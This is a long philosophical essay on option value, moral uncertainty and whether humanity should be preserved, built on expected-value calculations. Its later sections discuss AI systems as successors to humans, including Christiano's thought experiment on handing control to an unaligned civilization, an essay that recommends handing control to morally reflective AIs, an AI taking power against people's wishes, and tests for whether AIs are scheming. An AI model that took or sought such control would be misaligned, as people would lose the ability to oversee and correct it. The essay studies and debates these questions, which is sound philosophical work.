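| Credence in the more probable theory | If the chance of learning the truth is 10% | If it is 50% | If it is 90% |
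|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

People who are nearly sure of a theory should accept very little danger to test it. On this scale, the table is the same whichever theory they favor, so someone confident in the survival theory would have as little reason to wait as a confident utilitarian, and could choose NEVER.

Imperfect inquiry gives similar results. At p = 0.6, an inquiry that always produces a verdict and is right 80% of the time is worth as much as a 50% chance of certainty. An inquiry that is right no more than 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a verdict for the survival theory would leave total utilitarianism at least as probable as the survival theory. In the same way, the foundation still bought nets after the unreliable verdict.

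On the common scale of lives, waiting is very hard to justify. Learning that the survival theory is true would prevent a wrong equivalent to losing 10¹³ lives, while losing everything during the wait would forfeit 10⁵⁶ lives if total utilitarianism is true. At the same p and q, waiting is better only if r is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An imperfect inquiry would be useless unless it erred less than about once in 10⁴³ verdicts, because a less reliable one would leave the credence in total utilitarianism high enough that CONVERT is still the better choice. Someone who rejects conversion because of option value must therefore already have rejected this scale.

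SPLIT is also an alternative to WAIT. If each theory's best outcome is assigned a value of 1, SPLIT is worth almost exactly 1, so nobody offered SPLIT would wait in the hope of learning which of the two theories is true.

But anyone who chooses SPLIT still has to decide what the other galaxies should become. In MacAskill's example, a hedonist's best future might have people spend most of their lives on drugs that produce bliss, while someone who values knowledge and art might want people to discover fundamental truths and create great works. Each might regard the other's best future as nearly worthless.

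Suppose the 60% credence in total utilitarianism is divided equally between a version that calls for hedonium and one that calls for richer minds, and that each version assigns no value to the other's product. SPLIT with hedonium is then worth 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and so is giving half the galaxies to each product. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.05, waiting is worth about 0.81, and it remains the better choice until r reaches about 18%. The preserve protects humans if we are wrong about their value, but it doesn't correct a mistake about the value of anything else.

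### What delay costs

The formula leaves out the energy wasted while people think. Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss in *Astronomical Waste* for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10¹³ stars. If advanced computers powered by those stars ran simulated minds, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives. If only biological humans count, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second. The survival theory assigns this figure to ending humanity in the conversion case.

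The loss is a tiny fraction of the total, though. Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, used the age of the universe to argue that its accessible value shrinks by at most about one part in ten billion per year. Waiting 300 years would then lose at most about three parts in a hundred million, which would not change any figure in the table.

This is why even someone certain of total utilitarianism might accept a long wait. She has nothing to learn about which theory is true, so in the formula CONVERT is worth 1 to her and WAIT is worth 1 − r. But conversion could go wrong. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. At Christiano's maximum rate, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 100 million years.

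A utilitarian would want to answer some factual questions first, such as whether her machines would be conscious. Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a wealthy and capable civilization of machines without consciousness, where nobody enjoys the wealth. At Christiano's rate, removing a one-in-a-million chance that her utilitronium would feel nothing would justify a delay of 10,000 years. She would also want to find the most efficient design, since a small inefficiency repeated across the cosmos would lose far more value than a late start. It might even be best to store energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations would take less of it. Bostrom describes a delay of several million years as "brief" in this context.

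The person-affecting view gives a different answer because present people do not have millions of years. They might gain enormously from advanced technology if it arrived in time to stop them aging, so Bostrom thinks people who hold this view must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. A 300-year wait would keep humanity alive, but everyone now living would probably die before it ended.

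### Whether there is a truth to learn

The argument for waiting assumes that there are moral truths to learn, but MacAskill replies that it needs only a minimal kind of moral realism, on which moral claims can be true or false and people can have better or worse evidence for them. Some subjectivists think that what a person ought to do depends on what she would want if she were fully rational, which she can be wrong about and can learn more about. He thinks subjectivists should be more optimistic about inquiry, because they are only trying to discover what they value.

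This reply creates a problem for a decision about the cosmos, because what one person would want after full reflection may differ from what another would want. MacAskill admits that subjectivism may therefore make moral philosophy less useful for influencing others. If everyone learned their own answer and half favored conversion, waiting would have removed all the uncertainty but left a conflict. People would then have to bargain over the galaxies, as they could have done at the start.

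Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval, rather than beliefs. In 2014, MacAskill thought that recent versions of this view aimed to allow for moral credences and for being correct or mistaken. In the 2020 book, MacAskill and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that non-cognitivists have great difficulty explaining moral uncertainty at all. If they are right, the problem applies equally to waiting and to every other method that uses p, including expected choiceworthiness and the parliament.

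Someone who suspects that nothing matters, but is not certain of it, still has a reason to inquire. If she is right, she loses nothing by waiting, and if she is wrong, a great deal may depend on finding out.

### Whether inquiry makes progress

The hardest number to defend is q. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people estimate it from how often a given amount of study has changed their minds and how much difference the changes made. They cite philosophers who changed history, including Locke, Mill, Marx and Peter Singer, who helped start the animal rights movement. They also argue that past generations committed terrible wrongs, such as slavery and the subjection of women, partly because of false moral views, so it would be surprising if ours were the first generation whose moral views were even broadly correct.

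The list of philosophers is good evidence that moral arguments influence people, but weaker evidence that those arguments lead people toward the truth. Not everyone regards Marx's influence on communism as progress, and people who change their views usually regard the change as an improvement, whether or not it is one. The abolition of slavery is better evidence, since few people doubt it was progress. But abolition mostly involved extending concern to people whose suffering was obvious, so it may be little evidence that philosophers will settle how to compare human survival with a universe full of bliss.

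The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that people who change their minds may simply be overconfident. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people probably often overreact to new moral arguments, but think that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also make people too slow to change.

The formula assumes that people who fail to learn the truth know they have failed, but they may be overconfident. Suppose the half who fail become convinced of the wrong theory and act on it. With r = 0.05, waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, less than the 0.6 for CONVERT now. Inquiry that ends in false certainty can therefore be worse than no inquiry. MacAskill similarly writes that a philosopher who spreads seductive but poor arguments might do something incredibly bad.

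Improving the inquiry can also matter about as much as improving the odds of survival. In the original example, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.038 to the value of waiting, almost as much as the 0.04 from eliminating the 5% risk of losing everything. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, argues against Bostrom's principle that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority, because people can influence the long-term future in many other ways. The essay concedes that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. The formula assumes futures of this all-or-nothing kind, yet it still supports improving inquiry as well as preventing disasters.

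### Whether the choice stays open

Waiting preserves a choice only if people can still make it later. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can sit on the launch pad or travel through space for a long time, but in between it has to keep burning fuel, and if it hovers it will eventually crash. He thinks humanity is in a similar transition and should look for a path that leads to safety instead of trying to stay where it is.

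In the conversion case, people already have the technology to convert galaxies. Everyone who can use it has to hold back for centuries while others continue to argue that conversion is a duty. Global surveillance might restrain them, but Bostrom warns that control on that scale would create its own risk of permanent stagnation or a repressive totalitarian regime. The result could be lock-in, in which values or institutions can no longer be changed. WAIT would then have become NEVER, even though no one had decided that the survival theory was true.

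This kind of lock-in is less bad than losing everything, since NEVER is worth 0.4 when p is 0.6. With q = 0.5 and a 5% risk of losing everything, waiting is still better than CONVERT if the chance of being locked into NEVER is below 40%. The calculation assumes that the locked-in regime gives people a good human future, as the survival theory requires. A totalitarian regime might be worth nothing on either theory, in which case its probability should count toward r.

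MacAskill says that if humanity survives, it will always have the option of letting itself go extinct later. But in his model, immediate extinction has the higher expected value if there is more than a one-in-four chance that humanity would carry on even after research showed that new people are bad. The EA Forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* gives a reason to doubt that humanity would use the option, since the inhabitants of the worst futures are very unlikely to have the ability or motivation to reflect carefully and change course.

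## Whether future decision-makers would choose better

In the forest example, waiting was worth 80 because later generations would keep the forest if it turned out to be valuable. If there is an even chance that the land will pass to people who will build the road whatever they learn, waiting is worth 70. If those people are certain to inherit the land, waiting is worth 60, no more than building now. An option has value only if whoever holds it uses it well, and several writers argue that in the worst futures nobody in charge would do so.

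### Futures worse than extinction

The objection matters most to people who think survival could be worse than extinction. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, calls a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale an s-risk. Most people would agree that some futures are worse than an empty universe, but they disagree about how much suffering that takes. A total utilitarian may think a future wonderful if 99% of an astronomically large population are very well off and 1% suffer greatly, but Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, counts it among the outcomes that people concerned about s-risks should try to prevent.

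Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. Examples include negative utilitarianism, which puts preventing intense suffering ahead of everything else, and the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Gloor estimates that a view can value happiness and still be downside-focused if it makes reducing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

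Such views give humans little protection in the conversion case. If utilitronium never suffers, a theory that counts only suffering ranks CONVERT above NEVER, because surviving humans will sometimes suffer. WAIT may be worse than either, since it leaves time for something to go terribly wrong. But people who hold such a theory would have reason to be wary of conversion too, because, as Gloor warns, a botched attempt to create as many happy minds as possible might leave some of those minds suffering.

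### Why the worst futures offer no choice

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider one option, deciding later not to settle space. Future people would use it better than we could only if they had better values, understood better what settlement would be like, or were more willing and able to act on moral reasons. To stay home, they would need to do well on all three, because they would have to resist strong economic incentives and make sure that no group left. But people that good would probably settle space in a fairly good way, so they would seldom need the option. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected harm lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would now.

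In the master's thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) grants that we are uncertain about what matters and that extinction is more or less irreversible. He thinks the weak step in Bostrom's argument is the assumption that future people will be able to act on what they learn. On his account, preserving humanity has option value only if future humanity is both able and willing to change course, and even then people would nearly always find something better to do with a disappointing future than end it. He adds that the ability to end humanity could do harm, because a small group might use it when the future looked wonderful.

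Gloor objects to the argument's implication that people unsure whether a downside-focused view is right should prevent extinction now and leave both moral philosophy and the prevention of suffering to later generations. If those generations turn out to be careful altruists, they will act on the downside-focused view in "precisely the one instance where it is least needed". Gloor worries more about events passing a point of no return that nobody expected. We may be better placed than our descendants to prevent that, since they may come too late.

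DiGiovanni argues that anyone who wants to keep options open has a reason to prevent astronomical suffering as well as extinction. Futures with such suffering tend to be ones in which ordinary human values have lost control, so they destroy options too. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 forum post that collects these arguments, also expresses doubt that people would reflect carefully and coordinate to do the best thing even in futures that go fairly well, though the argument doesn't depend on this doubt. One reader objected to the title because the post criticizes a reason for preventing extinction, not the general case for keeping options open.

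In the conversion case, the people who choose WAIT already have the technology and take the moral question seriously. The objection therefore applies to them only to the extent that they may lose control, or change for the worse, before they decide.

### A calculation with three futures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity survives and a later generation must decide whether to settle other planets. Extinction is worth 0, and so is surviving without settling. If wise people are in charge, settlement is equally likely to be worth 10 or −5, and they will learn which before they decide. Settling regardless would be worth 2.5 on average, and settling only when it is good would be worth 5. Indifferent people would settle whatever they learned and cause suffering as a side effect, and malicious people would cause far more of it on purpose.

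| Who is in charge | Probability | Value if everyone settles regardless | Value if people can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise people | 40% | 2.5 | 5 |
| Indifferent people | 50% | −2 | −2 |
| Malicious people | 10% | −20 | −20 |
| Expected value | | −2 | −1 |

The option changes only the first row. It adds 1 to the expected value, but survival is still worse than extinction. If the malicious future were worth −5 instead of −20, the option would again add 1, but this would raise the total from −0.5 to 0.5 and make survival better than extinction. How much the option matters therefore depends heavily on how bad the bad futures are, which nobody knows.

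In a similar example, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose that reflection is equally likely to lead us to a view focused on preventing disvalue or to a balanced one, and that good and indifferent actors are equally likely to control the future.

| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| View focused on preventing disvalue | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

Good actors who came to accept the first view would not settle space, so the option changes −10 to 0 and leaves the other three numbers unchanged. The average rises from −3.75 to −1.25. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made these numbers up too. In a separate model, where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, they estimated the option's value at 0.07.

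Bad futures also reduce the value of WAIT. In the earlier example, with a 5% risk of a disaster that counted as 0, waiting was worth 0.76 and converting at once was worth 0.6. If the disaster is instead a future of suffering, worth −v on the same scale, waiting is worth 0.76 − 0.05v, and it is better than converting only if v is below 3.2. Someone who thinks the worst futures are ten times as bad as the best are good should therefore not accept a 5% risk of one to learn which theory is true.

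### What remains of the argument

The value of keeping the option to decide later depends on why someone doubts that the future will be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option is worth a lot if she expects decent people to be in charge but doesn't know which moral view is right, and worth nothing if she doubts that future people will care about morality at all. In their example, if future actors are certain to be good, the average value of the future rises to 45 without the option and 50 with it. If they are certain to be indifferent, the average is −52.5 either way.

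Gloor rejects the claim that a 1% to 20% credence in upside-focused views, which give most weight to achieving very good futures, is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority. He still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important. Even after long reflection, there might be suffering left for careful people to prevent. Our descendants might also discover something that fundamentally changes how we see these questions, such as how to do ethics in an infinite universe.

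He also describes a correlation between the views people reach after reflection and what the future contains. If many people come to hold upside-focused views, they will probably create more of what those views value. Suppose, on a single scale, that the future is worth 10 on the upside-focused view if most people adopt that view and 2 if they don't. On the downside-focused view, it is worth −1 if most people adopt that view and −6 if they don't. Suppose also that everyone has an even chance of ending up with either view. If one person's conclusion is independent of other people's, the future is worth 1.25 on average by the view she ends up with. If everyone reaches the same conclusion, it is worth 4.5 on average.

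This is a good reason to be more optimistic about futures in which people reflect, but not about futures in which nobody does. It also assumes that other people's reflection resembles one's own.

### Improving the future or ending it

Most writers who press the objection do not conclude that extinction would be better, even though survival's value of −1 in the first calculation seems to imply it. The forum post explicitly rejects increasing extinction risk and recommends improving the future humanity will have if it survives. In the calculation, moving five percentage points of probability from the malicious future to the wise one raises the expected value from −1 to 0.25. That is a bigger gain than the option provides, and it makes survival worth having. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly favors targeted, "non-extinctionist" efforts, because on nearly every moral view less suffering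 is better if all else is equal.

But this reply works only if someone can change the probabilities. If nobody can, the sum still favors extinction, and a person who wants to keep humans alive needs another reason. Gloor offers one. He thinks morality includes concern for those who suffer, but also duties to respect and cooperate with other people, most of whom want humanity to continue. He suggests a compromise in which people with downside-focused views accept efforts to prevent extinction, and others help reduce s-risks in return. Delegates in a moral parliament might make this kind of deal, and it protects humans better than the option-value argument does because it doesn't depend on descendants being wise.

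Other arguments support the opposite conclusion. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs extinction and astronomical suffering together, partly because measures against one may increase the other. Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that even people who accept that the long-term future matters most should use a decision theory that can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He finds that such theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction. As a rough illustration, counting the harm in the malicious future twice lowers the improved total from 0.25 to −0.75.

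A limit on how good the future can be has a similar effect. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi consider the view that a happy civilization of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible, while suffering gets worse in proportion to its scale. If all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach could hold misery, the worst future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Human survival would then have negative expected value if the chance of that future were above one in 10²². This is fanaticism again, but here the enormous stakes favor extinction. Someone who refused to let 10⁵⁶ blissful lives settle the choice of CONVERT has the same grounds for rejecting this argument.

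### The long reflection

If an option's value depends on who holds it, the obvious remedy is to make sure wise people hold it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, and only then try to achieve it. He calls the middle stage the long reflection. MacAskill defends the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In the conversion case, the long reflection amounts to choosing WAIT under conditions that keep the risk of disaster low and the chance of learning high.

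Gloor sees a further benefit for people who want to cooperate. If everyone agreed to care about whatever views people would reach after careful reflection, they could look for actions that are good according to all the likely views, and nobody would gain by exploiting anyone else's values. He adds that this requires a fairly accurate idea of what those views would be.

A long reflection may not settle population ethics. Because every known theory has serious problems, Rozendal expects no resolution soon. The reflection could still be useful if it narrowed the disagreement.

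It might also never start, or end early, because of lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. A machine with human-level general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since people can copy software exactly, store backups in many places and check later versions against the original. Short-lived power can become permanent in stages. In their example, a dictator secures ten years of rule, uses them to find a way to rule for twenty more, and has such machines by the end of that period.

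Space settlement could also end this reflection. DiGiovanni, citing MacAskill, argues that if people spread to other stars before reflecting together, the distances between them could severely reduce their ability to coordinate on any moral priority. MacAskill and Assadi add that star systems may be easy to defend because attackers would have to travel so far, so the first settlers' values might persist. One group is enough to start settlement. Suppose a thousand groups can launch settlers and each has a 0.1% chance per century of doing so against everyone else's wishes. The chance that none does so in three centuries is about 5%.

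Holding every group back by force would itself risk lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi suggest milder measures, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, treaties that expire unless renewed, and spreading power over advanced AI so that no single country or company dominates. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, also lists encouraging widespread moral reflection before any lock-in. Each of these measures might allow some time for a long reflection but would not guarantee one.

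A commenter on the 2023 forum post worried that even a reflective, human-controlled future might be terrible, because many people have "horrifying values". They might accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous happiness, endorse harsh retribution, or punish outsiders and dissenters. The commenter compared humanity to machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips, but first stop to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. A believer in the survival theory could make a similar objection to utilitarians who spend a thousand years choosing between hedonium and richer minds.

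Brauner and Grosse-Holz would reply that future people are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we would want on reflection, because there are far more ways to differ than to be opposed. In one estimate, which they call a wild guess, they assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to aims we would share as to aims directly opposed to ours. But they accept that indifference can do great harm, as in factory farming, where animals suffer although hardly anyone wants them to. The commenter also observes that the option-value argument works best when the options kept open are one's own. It appeals much more to someone who wants to do whatever humanity would conclude than to someone who already knows what she wants.

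### Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough

Bostrom has suggested, more optimistically, that many civilizations would converge over time on the best path if they survived and started out good enough. That would support his rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi doubt the convergence. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. If knowing what is good would motivate him to do it, he might avoid finding out so that he could keep his present aims. Great wealth could lead people to spend most of their resources on moral goals once they had satisfied their selfish ones, but their moral goal might be to build endless temples to a favored god.

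Concentrating on catastrophe could then do harm. MacAskill and Assadi imagine governments deciding whether to form a strong world government that would cut the extinction risk from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%. The world government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a future without catastrophe is otherwise worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it, but following maxipok would still mean forming it.

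The loss of diversity might also make people less likely to learn. With the 60% credence and 50% chance of learning used above, a wait with a 1% risk of disaster is worth 0.792. Removing the risk reduces this value if it lowers the chance of learning below 48%.

Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, so one hypothetical exception doesn't refute it. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the stronger claim that, in decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. This claim would follow, with some modest assumptions, from a premise they call Dichotomy, that whatever we do, futures will be either close to worthless or extremely valuable, with little in between.

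They argue that Dichotomy is not robust to moral and empirical uncertainty. If someone gives some credence to a theory on which futures fall into two clusters and some to a theory on which they don't, her expected distribution will include futures between the clusters. In the conversion case, for example, NEVER was worth 0.4 at a 60% credence in total utilitarianism, which is neither a catastrophe nor a success.

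MacAskill and Assadi admit that the argument is too quick. If the best futures are far more valuable on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories could dominate the average. On some ways of comparing theories, this happens with the view that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi resist this conclusion by pointing out that the same reasoning would give still more weight to increasingly extreme versions of the view, until the expected value was probably undefined. Total utilitarians who favor CONVERT because of the 10⁵⁶ lives at stake cannot easily use this defense, since they have already let the theory with the largest stakes determine their choice.

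## Whether the ones who learn must be human

Waiting is valuable in the conversion case because someone may find out which moral theory is true and then act on it. So far the learners have been human, but the option-value argument requires only a being that can learn what matters and steer the future accordingly. If another kind of mind could do both better than we can, people who want to keep the option open would have a reason to hand it over to that mind. The replaceable-learner problem is that the argument would then give nobody a reason to keep humans.

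### A capacity, not a species

Bostrom's definition of an existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential, not to humans. But *Existential Risks* (2002), which gives an early version of the definition, also describes such a risk as a danger to humankind as a whole. The two descriptions cover the same events as long as humans are the only intelligent life from Earth. They would differ if people built artificial minds that outlived them and flourished. These minds would come from Earth and be intelligent, and their potential might exceed ours, so the loss of humankind would not count as an existential catastrophe under the definition.

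Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, explains that Bostrom also sorts risks by scope and intensity. In this scheme, an existential risk is terminal and affects everyone now alive and every possible future generation. This doesn't settle whether the learners must be human either, since artificial minds might count as later generations of ours.

Bostrom's 2013 option-value argument has the same structure. He wants to preserve a capacity, our ability to recognize value and steer the future by it. Humans could survive but lose this capacity under a regime that permanently ended moral inquiry, and machines could have it after humans died out. Bostrom therefore needs another argument for his wish to leave the Milky Way to humans.

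### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, creativity and philosophical insight. It also assumes that they will find it fairly easy to leave out human failings such as aging, cruelty and bias. Shiller's moral premise is that if we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.

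Shiller supports the premise with a case in which we lower future well-being. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by warming the planet, even though many of those who would suffer later would not have existed without that choice. No particular person ends up worse off, so the wrong must lie in choosing a lower overall level of well-being than was available. Shiller argues that we likewise have a reason to choose a level higher than our own. If artificial creatures could live much better lives on fewer resources, he concludes, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the resources to them.

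Shiller rules out force and suicide. He suggests that people could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or that each human generation could be much smaller than the last. He claims only that this would be the good and decent thing to do, not that we have an obligation to do it.

Shiller's argument is about welfare and doesn't rely on moral uncertainty. But minds with philosophical insight at least equal to ours could continue our moral inquiry and also live better lives. So if his first assumption is true, someone who values humanity only for its moral inquiry has no grounds to object to his argument.

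### Successors that want to find out

A brilliant successor might not care about what matters. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked which unaligned AIs (those that do not try to do what people want) would still be good successors. According to *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on his post, he separates AIs whose preferences fit human values from AIs that can suffer in ways that should concern us. An AI that can suffer might deserve kindness and still be a terrible choice to run the future.

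In Christiano's main example, a thought experiment, people simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until a civilization appears, then show it the real world and give it control while it is still slightly less advanced than they are. Nobody designed its values, but before handing over control, the people can watch how it behaves, and in particular whether it would do the same for a civilization it had simulated. This test is a version of the Golden Rule. A civilization that would hand control to anyone should fail, because choosing it would amount to choosing at random.

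It seems right to object that people would pass control to such a civilization only because they expected its values to resemble their own, but the resemblance could be quite abstract. The civilization might care about fairness and truth but find human art and family life baffling. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 forum post, suggests that many people dismiss unaligned AI too quickly because they picture a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

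Christiano would still strongly prefer an aligned AI even if people knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. An aligned AI gives people longer to think before doing anything irreversible. Here option value favors human control, but only as a reason not to hand it over now. A cautious successor could also keep options open.

MacAskill has considered successors of that sort, in a passage that Wei Dai, who writes about the role of philosophy in AI safety, quotes in an online question to MacAskill's coauthor Fin Moorhouse. The passage discusses morally uncertain AIs that want to do good *de dicto*, meaning that they want to do whatever is good, rather than wanting particular things, such as healthy forests, that may or may not be good. Such an AI would have a reason to reflect before converting a galaxy, even if it had taken power against our wishes. MacAskill told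 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that the character people give AI can affect how good the future is if AI takes over. But in the passage Dai quotes, he thinks companies are unlikely to build such AIs, because they probably won't have thought about the issue and have little motive to improve futures in which humans have lost control.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous utilitarian writer, recommends deliberately handing control to AIs. The writer expects people to ignore true moral advice if it is strange enough, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and compares keeping humans in charge with wise AIs as advisers to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise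 between moral theories, and that such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. The AIs would first have to show, among other things, that they are not scheming, that they are good at philosophy, and that they will keep revising their values.

### A human future is one of the options

None of these proposals makes human extinction neutral with respect to the inquiry, because the value of a human future is one of the questions being investigated. In the conversion case, with a 60% credence in total utilitarianism, a 50% chance of learning the truth and a 5% risk of losing everything, waiting was worth 0.76. If successors replace humans before the waiting begins, the result changes. Successors who discover that total utilitarianism is true can convert the cosmos and get the full value of 1, but if they discover that the survival theory is true, it is too late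 to save humanity and they get 0. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, even if the successors are certain to learn the truth. Converting at once is worth 0.6, so the successors' inquiry has no value.

Nonhuman successors might store human genomes and bring the species back if its survival turned out to matter. This might repair the loss for someone who values the existence of *Homo sapiens*, but not for someone who values an unbroken human history.

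The calculation is a reason not to replace humans, but it doesn't require that they take part in the inquiry. People could keep a preserve, as in SPLIT, and let artificial minds decide what the other galaxies should become. When the 60% credence was divided between hedonium and richer minds, a wait in which humans did the learning was worth about 0.81. If artificial inquirers had a 90% chance of learning the truth, the wait would be worth 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 0.92. The case for human learners therefore depends on reasons to doubt that artificial inquirers would have so high a chance of learning the truth.

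### Human judgments as evidence

Moral philosophers test theories against judgments about cases. The case of a doctor who kills one patient to save five counts against maximizing welfare because almost everyone who considers it is appalled. If humans disappeared, their successors would still have the written record of human judgments, but they could not ask humans about new cases.

Human judgment is not a very good instrument. Dai points out that philosophers who have read the same literature can reach very different conclusions. He describes the arguments on any question as a tree with too many branches for anyone to explore, so inquirers have to rely on intuition to decide which to follow. AIs may have poor intuition about this, or may produce so much philosophy that no human can read it in time.

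How much the successors need humans depends on what there is to learn. If moral truths are independent of anyone's attitudes, successors might develop better judgment than ours and use it instead. If what is right depends on what people would want after reflection, the successors have to learn about humans. Bentham's Bulldog allows for the second possibility, proposing that if there are no moral facts, the AIs should act like a parliament in which each theory has as many seats as it would have adherents among ideally reflective humans. In the essay's example, 50% of them would accept the total view, 30% a person-affecting view and 20% a critical-level view. Nobody could work out the real percentages without studying humans closely.

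Even so, this reason would weaken as knowledge improved. Once successors could predict what humans would conclude about any case, they would learn nothing by asking. That would take a long time, because the successors would have to check their predictions against real people. The most important predictions are also the hardest to check, because they concern what people would think after centuries of reflection.

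### Consciousness and sincerity

A learner might not have to be conscious, since a machine that felt nothing could still detect that an argument was invalid. But if welfare is pleasure, the machine would have to rely on others to tell it why pleasure is worth having.

Shiller briefly argues for attributing experiences to artificial minds. We think other animals have experiences like ours when similar cognitive processes lead them to behave as we do, and the same test could apply to machines. However, a system that has learned from human writing may describe feelings only because people do. Shiller grants that it is "very reasonable" to think we can never know whether anyone has created an artificial mind. If so, the doubt will always count against replacing humans. But he considers this a precarious position for someone who finds his conclusion repugnant, because a better understanding of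 minds could remove the doubt.

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant worried that moral knowledge might depend on a moral sense that AIs lack. Moorhouse saw no strong reason why AIs could not reason morally as humans do, but he thought it fair to worry that they might only appear to do so while telling people what they want to hear. Training works best where there are many uncontroversial correct answers, and ethics has few. Dai warns that AIs could even slow philosophical progress if they became better at making bad ideas persuasive than at finding good ones.

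Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could check an AI by looking for good behavior when it could get away with misbehaving, inspecting its internal workings, or asking professional philosophers whether it is better than the best of them. Governments could also require the leading companies' AIs to agree before handing power to them. The first two checks might eventually settle whether an AI is sincere, but the last two are weaker evidence that it is wise, so doubts about its wisdom could remain. AIs trained on much the same texts may make the same mistakes, and philosophers may be unable to tell insight from sophistry in arguments beyond their own ability.

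### Handing over as an irreversible choice

Replacing humans is itself an irreversible decision under uncertainty, so the option-value argument applies to it too. Suppose people are 80% sure that the artificial inquirers are sound, and would lose everything if they were wrong about that. Handing over the inquiry now would be worth 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74, which is less than the 0.81 they would get by continuing it themselves. If a perfectly reliable test were available, they could hand over the inquiry if the artificial inquirers passed and continue it themselves otherwise. Testing first would be worth about 0.90, so it would be better than never handing over unless the test carried more than about a 10% risk of losing everything.

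At 99% confidence, handing over at once would be worth about 0.912 and testing first about 0.920, so a risk of about 0.9% would be enough to make testing a mistake. The case for delay weakens as people become more confident, though they could become confident for bad reasons.

In response to the worry about irreversibility, Bentham's Bulldog argues that leaving power with humans could also be irreversible, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. The essay recommends giving humans a legal way to take back control. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes expiry dates for major new laws and institutions, especially on questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AIs should have. It cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, and Intelsat, an international satellite project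 that began under interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones about nine years later.

A much more powerful party might ignore an expiry date on its control. Even if it honored the date, it could return control only to people who still existed. So the comparison between human and AI power works for handing over decisions, but not for replacing humans.

### Humans as instruments of inquiry

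All three reasons treat humans as useful. Their judgments are evidence, they can check what successors claim, and they can take over again if something goes wrong. These tasks might need only a few thousand people. Shiller would accept a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, and the option-value argument could justify something similar for the sake of moral knowledge. For that purpose, how well those people lived would matter only if it affected their judgment. Once they had nothing more to contribute, the argument would give no reason to have another generation.

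People who value humans for their own sake want more than this. Moorhouse distinguishes a "humanity forever" view from the idea of a "worthy successor", which he associates with the writer Dan Faggella. On the "humanity forever" view, a future run by AIs might seem to lack what we care about, even if the AIs reflected deeply on morality and did nothing offensive. On the "worthy successor" view, a great future would have to be radically different from the present, perhaps with different beings in it. Someone who holds the "humanity forever" view would still want humans around after the inquiry had ended, so option value cannot be her main reason for preserving humanity.

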